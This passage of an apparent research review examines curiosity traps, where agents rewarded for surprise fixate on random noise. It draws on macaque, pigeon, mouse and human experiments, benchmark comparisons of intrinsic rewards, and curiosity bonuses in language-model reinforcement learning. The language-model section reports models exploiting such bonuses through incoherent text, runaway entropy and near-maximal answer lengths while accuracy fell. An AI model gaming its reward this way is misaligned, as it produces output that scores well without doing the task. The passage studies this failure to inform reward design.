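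Looking at something takes little effort, though, and an animal that stares at a surprising event may do nothing to make it happen again. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, tested whether monkeys would act to repeat one. Japanese macaques played a touchscreen game that never gave them food. They chose between two buttons, each of which made a puppet pop up twice from behind a hedge:

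| Button | Where the puppet appeared | Variance of its position |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise | Close to one fixed place | 0.03 |
| Intermediate noise | Around a place that moved after every five presses of the button | 0.15 |
| High noise | Anywhere, with no stable centre | 0.45 |

The monkeys already preferred certain colours and sides of the screen, so the researchers also ran sessions in which the buttons produced a bell tone but no puppet. The puppet raised the chance of choosing the intermediate button from 47.5 to 57.1 percent when the other button was low-noise, and from 46.4 to 59.9 percent when the other button was high-noise.

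The high-noise button worked like a remote control that picks a random channel, and an agent rewarded for surprise would have preferred it. The intermediate button gave the monkeys a location to learn and then changed it, so they always had more to learn. An agent rewarded for learning progress would probably have chosen as the monkeys did.

But the effect was small and the evidence is weak, because only eight monkeys in the first experiment and five in the second played enough to be included. The monkeys in the first experiment also took longer to press again as trials and sessions went on, which may mean they were losing interest even though the intermediate button kept giving them new places to learn.

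Biologists call it habituation when an animal responds less and less to something that keeps recurring. Hall, Bradshaw and Robinson (2002), in *Object play in adult domestic cats*, studied habituation in cats, which tire of a toy that stays the same. An agent rewarded for surprise would also lose interest in that toy, because it becomes predictable. The harder test is whether an animal tires of something that stays unpredictable, since a trapped agent never tires of its coin.

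### How many choices remain

If people explore because they expect to use what they find, they should explore more when they have longer to use it. *Humans use directed and random exploration* (Wilson, Geana and colleagues, 2014) tested this with short games in which people chose between two slot machines. They had one free choice in some games and six in others.

*Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* explains that each machine's payouts varied around an average the player didn't know. The researchers fixed the first four plays in advance, so they could show a player three payouts from one machine and only one from the other. After that, the player chose freely.

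Trying the less familiar machine is more worthwhile when more choices remain, as with the fixed unknown option in the earlier example. Kidd and Hayden report that people were accordingly more likely to explore when they had more choices left. Rats in a maze version of the game did the opposite, so the pattern may not hold for other animals.

This supports the idea that a long horizon for task reward encourages exploration, as bandit theory predicts. But every play in the game earned points, so nothing in it resembled a noisy television, and the results can't show whether people with a long horizon would ignore one.

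### People with a noisy television

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a noisy television into a search task for people. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three disks below each image. Three of the images were goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and participants had to find a goal five times. They knew the three values but not the number of images or how they were connected.

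A path of six images led to a goal. At each image, one disk led forward and another led to a dead end, from which the participant could return to the start. At the fourth image, the remaining disk led to a random image in the television, a group of 50 images that did not include the goal. From there, two disks led to another random image in the group, and the third always led back to the path.

Each random jump carries about 5.6 bits of surprise, even for someone who understands the network perfectly. New images also keep appearing for a long time. After 50 jumps, a participant would have seen about 32 of them, and seeing them all would take more than 200 jumps on average.

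The end of the path nearly always led to the same goal, where 21 of the 57 people in the analysis found 2 francs, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. Participants therefore differed in how much more they could still hope to find. People who had found less searched longer before returning to the goal and spent a larger share of their time among the random images. Those who had found 2 francs searched as long in the last round as they had in the second.

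This group had a good reason to keep looking, since better goals existed and nobody had told them where. But in principle they could have worked out that the random images didn't lead to a better goal and spent less time there. The people who had already found 4 francs are stronger evidence of a trap, because they knew nothing better existed. They went to the random images less, but some still went.

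Afterwards, the researchers gave the participants some of the images and asked them to draw the connections. Thirty of the 57 correctly drew the whole path from the dead ends to the last image before the goal, so they weren't simply lost.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared the participants' choices with those of four simulated agents. One pursued only the task reward, while the other three each received an additional intrinsic reward, for novelty, surprise or information gain. The more rarely an agent had seen an image, the more novel it was. The novelty-seeking agent matched most participants best, followed by the one that sought information gain. By the last round, the novelty-seeking agent predicted more than 60 percent of their choices, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But the model has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers don't claim that it describes how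 people think.

If the model is right, people got distracted because the images were unfamiliar, not because the jumps were unpredictable. If the television had only eight channels, a reward for novelty would become much weaker as the images grew familiar, while a reward for surprise would still give 3 bits for every press. The experiment doesn't show how long people would stay once they knew all the images, because there were so many.

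The participants also left the television in every round and went back to the goal, so they were distracted but not permanently stuck. The researchers compare them to social media users who keep scrolling through new videos when they have better things to do. Both have to act to see something new, which the researchers point out is different from watching static on a screen.

### Paying for useless news

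Animals also choose information they can't use. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) gave two thirsty monkeys a choice between two coloured targets. Whichever target they chose, a symbol appeared, and a few seconds later they got either a large or a small drink, with equal probability. One target led to a symbol that showed which drink was coming, and the other led to a random symbol.

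One monkey chose the informative target about 80 percent of the time, and the other chose it nearly always. Neither got more water by doing so. To test whether they wanted the warning so they could prepare to drink, the researchers added a second symbol that always announced the size of the drink well before it came. The monkeys still preferred to know immediately.

At first this looks like a taste for surprise, but an agent rewarded for surprise would make the opposite choice. If the symbol has two equally likely shapes, the rewards are:

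| Target | Surprise at the symbol | Surprise at the drink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Random | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The random target gives as much surprise at first and more later, so it is better at every γ above 0. The monkeys gave up that extra surprise to end their uncertainty about the water sooner.

A reward for information about the water would explain their choice, because a bit of information is worth more if it comes earlier. If the drink comes ten steps after the symbol, waiting until then to get the bit reduces its value from 1 to 0.35 at γ = 0.9, but only to 0.90 at γ = 0.99. An agent with a longer horizon for information would therefore give up less to get it early.

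*Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes in decisions* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) reports that monkeys reliably gave up water for advance information about gambles. According to the University of Rochester, they accepted about 25 percent less water. Hayden said the monkeys played these gambles repeatedly and "never get bored of them".

Mice do something similar. *Wouldn't you like to know?* (Thau, 2026) describes an experiment in which thirsty mice could choose between two ports with the same chance of water. At one port, an odour signalled whether the water would come. The mice chose that port 78 percent of the time, and still preferred it when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, where the researchers work, reports that mice chose information more often when they had to wait longer for the drink. Discounting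 predicts this, because a longer wait makes late information worth less.

Birds give up the most reward for information. Ajuwon and colleagues report that pigeons and starlings prefer an informative option even when it is five times less profitable than the alternative. One explanation is that this would be a good choice in the wild. For example, an informative option might give food on one trial in five and an uninformative one on half of them, with one second to choose and another ten before food arrives. In the laboratory, the bird has to wait the ten seconds even if it knows that no food is coming, whereas in the wild it could leave and spend that time looking for food elsewhere.

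| Option | Food per minute if the bird must wait | Food per minute if it can leave after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Informative, food on 20% of trials | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Uninformative, food on 50% of trials | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A bird that can leave saves enough time to get more food from the poorer option. On this account, birds evolved to seek such news because it usually helps them find food, and they still seek it in the laboratory, where it doesn't help.

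A simpler explanation is that a signal that always comes before food may become rewarding in itself, while the bird pays little attention to the signal for no food. The bird would then choose the informative option to see the good news, not to reduce its uncertainty. Pigeons don't seem to seek signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes, which supports this explanation. *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement* (Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb, 2016) reports evidence for both motives in monkeys. Not all animals will give up food for the informative option. Rats stop choosing it when it means losing too much food, and researchers found no preference for it in goldfish, the only fish species tested.

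These animals resemble the agent that keeps shuffling a pack of cards to learn the new order. They already know the rules of the task, but there is a new fact to learn on every trial, and learning it seems to be rewarding even when they can't act on it. If only learning rules were rewarding, they would have no reason to choose the informative option. So a preference for information can lead an animal to make unprofitable choices repeatedly, even if it has no interest in noise.

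### Food at unpredictable times

Unpredictable rewards can also keep an animal working. On a variable-ratio schedule, food comes after a number of responses that varies around an average, as a slot machine pays out after an unpredictable number of plays. Rats and pigeons on such schedules respond quickly and steadily, and they keep responding long after the food stops.

This persistence doesn't need a reward for surprise, because even a rat that cared only about food should persist longer after unpredictable rewards. Suppose each press of a lever has a one in twenty chance of bringing food. Twenty presses in a row will bring no food about 36 percent of the time, so a rat that sees this has little reason to think that anything has changed. Even 60 presses in a row will bring no food about 5 percent of the time. If every press had brought food before, the rat could conclude from a single failure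 that something was different.

Checking a phone for messages is similar, but a message can arrive at any moment, so there is no time of day after which checking is pointless, as there is with the mailbox.

Some animals seem to like gambles, but not necessarily because they like uncertainty. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka mention earlier experiments in which macaques chose a drink of variable size over one of fixed size. The monkeys may have preferred the gamble because they paid more attention to the large drinks than to the small ones, or because they valued large drinks out of proportion to their size.

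When the food stops for good, the rat eventually stops pressing, whereas a trapped agent's coin never stops giving it reward.

### Hunger, habituation and evolution

Animals and people can therefore get stuck on useless surprises too, but hunger is one of several things that limit how long they stay. In the earlier example with the box and the exit, an agent with γ = 0.99 stayed at the box because staying was worth 100 and leaving only 82.6. Suppose the exit leads to food whose value rises by 1 for every step the agent goes without eating. After 22 steps, leaving is worth more than staying forever, so the agent goes to eat. Once it has eaten, the food is worth less again, and the agent may return to the box.

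Habituation could do more. Suppose each flip of the coin gives 5 percent less reward than the one before, although it is just as unpredictable. The value of staying at the box then has an upper limit of 20, however far ahead the agent looks:

| γ | Staying, no habituation | Staying, with habituation | Leaving for the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 16.8 | 82.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 19.6 | 98.1 |

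With habituation, a longer horizon no longer makes the trap stronger. Fatigue would have a similar effect if each flip took more effort than the last. A designer could give an agent either one, but habituation would also make it lose interest in a difficult problem it was still learning to solve. Habituation also might not be enough if the television always shows something new. The people who had found 2 francs showed no sign of tiring of the random images from one round to the next.

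A cat's patience at a mouse hole may be a product of evolution. Cats that get their meals from a bowl still stalk toys, which suggests that they find stalking rewarding whether or not they expect to eat. If so, the cat at the mouse hole doesn't need to calculate what a distant meal is worth, because natural selection favoured cats that enjoyed hunting. It may be patient because it gets a small reward at every step, as the agent at the box does, although the cat's reward comes from an activity that usually led its ancestors to food. This weakens the analogy as evidence that an agent with a long horizon would learn the same patience.

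The same process could explain why animals find some kinds of unpredictability attractive. Cats prefer toys that move erratically to still ones, and in the wild, small things that move erratically are often prey. Evolution had many generations to weaken rewards that led animals to starve while attending to something useless. By contrast, the designer of an artificial agent often chooses the curiosity bonus before training, and may judge the result by a game score that rises even when the agent is trapped.

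## How the remedies compare in shared tests and in language models

Most studies test a new curiosity reward in a few environments that the researchers picked themselves. They can't show whether one reward works everywhere, which a designer who has to choose a reward before training would like to know. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) gave six rewards to otherwise identical agents and ran the agents in thousands of randomly generated environments.

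### Six rewards in the same mazes

A program built each environment in three steps. It laid out a branching maze, expanded some of the places in it into grid-like rooms, and gave each room one of four properties:

| Room | Property |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing unusual |
| Sink | Many one-way connections lead into it, so the agent keeps ending up there |
| Source | Many one-way connections lead out of it to distant places |
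| Stochastic | Actions can move the agent to a random neighbouring place |

The main environments had 100 places, including four rooms of 16 places each. Each agent counted where its actions had led, used the counts to estimate the probability of each outcome, and planned with those estimates. A reward 50 steps away counted half as much as an immediate one, which corresponds to γ = 0.986 and a horizon of about 73 steps. All the agents had this horizon, so it can't explain the differences between them.

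| Reward | When it is high |
|---|---|
| Novelty | The agent reaches a place it has rarely visited |
| Surprise | An action leads somewhere the agent considered improbable |
| Information gain | The outcome changes the agent's estimates a lot |
| Empowerment | The new place offers many different outcomes that the agent can choose between reliably |
| Maximum occupancy | The outcome was improbable, or the agent's own choice of action was |
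| Successor-predecessor exploration | The new place is hard to reach except from where the agent just was |

Gruaz and colleagues judged the agents by how many places they found, how accurate their models became and how evenly they visited the whole environment. The third measure matters if the environment can change. An agent that explores everything once and then stays in one room may do well on the first two measures, but it will miss anything that later appears elsewhere.

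To see whether these objectives mattered in practice, the researchers also hid a task reward in the environments. They varied the layout to produce 135 classes of environment and found the same winners for each objective and the task that resembled it:

| Objective | Best single reward | Related task |
|---|---|---|
| Finding every place | Information gain | Find a reward that has been there from the start |
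| Accurate model | Information gain | Reach a reward that appears after 2,000 steps, knowing where it is |
| Even visiting | Novelty | Find a reward that appears after 2,000 steps, without being told |

These are averages, and the ranking changed with the layout. In environments with a sink, agents seeking novelty found new places fastest. Agents seeking information gain or surprise were slower because they tried every action, and many actions led back to the sink. When the researchers turned a straight line of places into a tree, novelty went from one of the best rewards for finding places to one of the worst. A novelty-seeking agent may prefer an action that leads to a fairly new place over one it has never tried, and miss a whole branch as a result.

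At first, rewarding surprise was competitive with rewarding information gain for finding places and learning an accurate model, even though some environments had a random room. But in runs of 10,000 steps, the surprise-seeking agents eventually spent a large share of their time in that room. Measuring only how much of the environment they had found would not have revealed the trap.

The two rewards are also hard to tell apart early in learning. When Gruaz and colleagues computed both for an agent that moved at random and was still learning, the correlation was at least 0.87. Both rewards are high for untried actions and low for familiar, predictable ones, but they differ for random outcomes that the agent already understands.

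### Why novelty and information gain work together

Suppose an agent knows its environment perfectly. It has spent half its time in a stochastic room of 16 places and divided the other half evenly among the remaining 84. The next step is worth:

| Reward | Inside the stochastic room | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | About 1 to 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Novelty | 5 bits | 7.4 bits |

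An agent rewarded for surprise stays in the room, while one rewarded for novelty leaves. Rewarding information gain gives the agent no reason to prefer staying or leaving, so it acts at random and, if the environment has a sink, spends most of its time in it.

Gruaz and colleagues therefore combined two of the rewards:

reward = α × information gain + (1 − α) × novelty

Information gain sends the agent to actions it hasn't tried, and novelty keeps it moving once there is nothing left to learn. An equally weighted combination of the two (α = 0.5) came close to the best single reward for all three objectives in every class of environment. It also did well on the tasks with hidden rewards.

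This is the best evidence so far for a general remedy, but the environments suit novelty because they contain a fixed number of places. The stochastic room resembles a television with 16 channels, which soon stops being novel. A television that always showed a new picture would keep producing novelty, and the people who searched for money among 61 images were apparently drawn to random images for that reason. Gruaz and colleagues also tuned how randomly the agents acted for each combination of reward, objective and environment class, which a designer facing an unknown environment couldn't do. They didn't test learning progress monitoring or Curiosity-Critic.

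### When the agent learns its own description of the world

The agents in that study had exact information about their location. An agent that receives only images has to learn which differences between them matter, and *From Curiosity to Competence* found that this creates new ways to get stuck.

Its first agent, which also knew its position, explored a grid with walls, lava that killed it and ice on which it slipped at random. When rewarded for information gain, the agent found the most places but often slid into lava while trying to learn how the ice worked. After one visit to an ordinary cell, its model gave the observed outcome a probability of about 99 percent, whereas every slip on the ice could still change its estimates. When rewarded for empowerment, the agent stayed where it started and never died. The sum of the two rewards gave the best balance, as the agent explored most of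 the grid but avoided the ice once it recognised that it had little control there.

The second agent used Dreamer, a system that learns to convert images into compact codes and predict the next one. In a world with randomly moving walls, rewarding information gain led this agent to watch the walls, and it rarely reached the goal. The paper concludes that, in practice, information gain often fails to distinguish noise from what the agent has yet to learn.

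The way the agent calculated its reward suggests a more specific explanation. The agent compared the code it had predicted with the code it inferred after seeing the image. Suppose a wall is equally likely to move left or right, and the agent has learned this rule perfectly. It predicts each move with a probability of one half, so when it sees that the wall moved left, its beliefs about where the wall is change by log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. They change by 1 bit again every time the wall moves, so the agent keeps being rewarded for information about the latest event. Information gain about the rules would have fallen to zero. The result therefore counts against this approximation more than against the idea of rewarding learning.

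Agents seeking novelty failed in a different way. They counted how often they had seen each code, but the codes changed as the network trained, so a familiar view could keep seeming new. These agents got reward without going anywhere and saw the least variety of all.

Empowerment worked better in the worlds with random changes, where the agent had to keep moving to stay in control. In predictable worlds, the agent settled in open areas far from walls and lava. When the researchers later tested the agents on task reward in new layouts, combinations of empowerment and information gain usually did at least as well as either alone, although the advantage was smaller than for the first agent.

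### Switching between seeking and avoiding surprise

Another approach is to let the agent discover whether surprise is worth seeking. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) lets an agent choose before each episode whether to be rewarded or penalized for surprise. Surprise here means how improbable a situation is given the earlier ones in the episode, so it is closer to novelty than to prediction error.

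To choose, the agent treated the two options as slot machines and preferred the one that had produced the larger effect:

effect = |entropy with this option − entropy with random actions| / entropy with random actions

Entropy here measures how varied the situations in an episode are. Suppose random actions produce an entropy of 10, seeking surprise raises it to 16, and avoiding surprise lowers it to 8. Relative to random actions, seeking surprise changes entropy by 0.6 and avoiding it by only 0.2, so the agent learns to seek surprise.

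In a maze, the adaptive agent sought surprise and found the goal, while an agent that always avoided surprise stood still. In Tetris, the adaptive agent avoided surprise, which kept the board orderly and the game going. It also avoided surprise in a large field of randomly moving butterflies by catching them, which made the scene more predictable. It caught more than half of them without any task reward.

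But in a small field, the same agent learned to avoid butterflies. An agent moving at random already caught most of them, so catching the rest changed little. The rule measures how much difference the agent can make, not whether that difference is useful. In simplified versions of the games Seaquest, Space Invaders and Asterix, good play and random play produced similar entropy, so the rule gave little guidance about the task.

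This weakness could expose an agent to curiosity traps. If the agent had a button that filled its screen with random pictures, pressing it could greatly raise the entropy of its observations, and the rule might count that as successful control. Hugessen and colleagues didn't test such a button.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, each token the model writes is an action and the text so far is the observation. The task reward often comes only at the end, for example for a correct answer to a mathematics problem.

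*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports that nearly all of them use γ = 1, so the reward for a correct answer counts in full for the first token, however long the reasoning is. But a long horizon doesn't help if the model never finds a correct answer, as in a maze with a distant exit. Models also tend to settle on one way of answering early in training and stop trying others. Several groups have therefore added curiosity bonuses.

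The simplest bonuses reward a language model for text to which it assigned a low probability. In a maze, an agent's surprise comes from how the environment responds, even when the agent's own action triggered the response. A language model both writes the text and assigns the probabilities that determine the bonus, so it can always earn more by writing something strange. According to the survey, a model can inflate such bonuses with incoherent text.

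Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, proposed a bonus of this kind. Their measure of surprise is the average over all T tokens in an answer:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token)

Here p is the probability the model gave each token, and the logarithm is natural. This average is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Using a sum instead of the average would reward the model for writing longer answers, especially without discounting.

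The total reward is:

reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × B)

The task reward r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The researchers set α = 1 and κ = 3, so the bonus before weighting can't exceed one third of the size of the task reward. The weight ω falls during training. The table shows what the cap does when ω = 1 and every token has the same probability:

| Answer | Probability of each token | B | Reward without a cap | Reward with the cap |
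|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, expected | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.6 | 0.51 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Wrong, expected | 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Wrong, nonsense | 0.01 | 4.61 | 3.61 | −0.67 |

The cap makes every correct answer in the table earn more than every wrong one, whereas nonsense would otherwise earn more than any correct answer. The bonus reaches its maximum when tokens have a probability of about 0.72, so the model gains nothing by producing less likely tokens.

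The cap protects less on questions the model can't solve, because it limits how strange an answer needs to be but not how strongly training favours it. In the version with the best results, the model writes eight answers to each question. Training favours answers with above-average rewards, dividing each reward's distance from the average by how much the eight rewards vary. If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonus. If one unusual answer then earns a higher bonus than seven that score the same, it gets as strong a push as one correct answer among seven wrong ones would, because the division removes the difference in size.

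Dai and colleagues tested the method on a model with 4 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematics problems. The gain depended on how they reduced the bonus:

| Weight of the bonus during training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant | 48.2% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% |
| Stays high, then drops abruptly | 50.6% |

With a constant bonus, the variety of the model's output kept fluctuating, and average accuracy was no better than without curiosity. This fits the earlier argument that a bonus should disappear as training progresses. The gains are modest, and the researchers give no range across repeated training runs. They warn that a model could collect the bonus by producing improbable, low-quality text, but they don't report a case of this.

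The same researchers also tried a bonus that measures ignorance more closely. They trained several estimates of the value function on different parts of the data and rewarded the model where the estimates disagreed. With 16 estimates, average accuracy rose from 46.5 to 48.6 percent under a different training algorithm. The disagreement shrank by itself as the model gained experience, which a model's surprise at its own text doesn't automatically do, so they didn't reduce the weight of this bonus during training.

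### Safeguards and failures

Other methods add safeguards. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards improbable steps in reasoning, with a penalty that stops a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating the reward. *Count Counts* (2025) rewards a model for reasoning it has seldom produced before. Its filters ignore code in mathematics problems that don't need it, and discard isolated tokens with a high bonus. Like Looks's proposal to weight data by importance, these rules require designers to decide in advance which kinds of novelty shouldn't count.

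*Magistral* (2025), a report by the company Mistral on training models to reason, describes one of the closest documented cases of a runaway bonus. The researchers tried a common bonus for entropy, the model's average surprise at its own next token. Entropy fell despite the bonus when they trained a small model on mathematics alone, but rose out of control when they added programming problems and kept the bonus at the same strength. They got better results on both sets of problems by instead changing a training limit so that improbable tokens could gain probability faster. The failure shows that a bonus too weak for one set of problems can be too strong for another, but it isn't clear evidence that the model had learned to seek surprise for the reward.

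*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) documents a model exploiting an intrinsic reward based on token entropy. Accuracy on programming problems peaked at 16.6 percent after about 30 training steps and fell to 13.9 percent by step 160. The answers grew to about 8,100 tokens, close to the maximum length, and the entropy of the model's output approached zero. A penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented the very long answers, but accuracy still fell, from a peak of 16.0 percent to 12.7 percent. Because the output became almost completely predictable, this looks more like an agent settling where nothing surprises it than one drawn to random noise.

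A bonus may also be unnecessary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching for relevant paragraphs. One version received only task reward, while another received an extra 0.1 whenever it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the same batch had. The version without the bonus gained more new abilities. This supports the idea that task reward can be enough, but a hardware problem stopped the bonus run after 700 of 1,000 steps. The original model already tried 40 to 45 different series of searches per problem, so the bonus had little to add.

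Language models have no equivalent of the tests by Gruaz and colleagues. The survey found no study that compares the main curiosity bonuses on the same set of problems. It also suggests that confidence may be a better guide than novelty for a model already trained on a great deal of text. One method it describes, DACE, penalises certainty on hard problems and rewards it on easy ones. Like the surprise-adaptive agent, DACE switches between opposite incentives, but it does so based on the problem's difficulty.

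### Exploration in ARC-AGI-3

Unlike mathematics problems, the games in the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 come without a stated goal, so an agent must act to find out what each game requires. People can solve all of the games.

A model's high score can't show which explanation of curiosity traps is right unless the developer has published how it trained the model, because different kinds of training could produce the same score. The model may have learned to explore from a reward for learning, or from task reward across many similar games. It may also have learned from human writing how games usually work, which would give it something like a causal model before its first move.

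ARC-AGI-3 also measures how well a trained model plays, not how it would act if given a curiosity reward. A model that would exploit a surprise reward during training could still do well on the test if it gets no such reward there.
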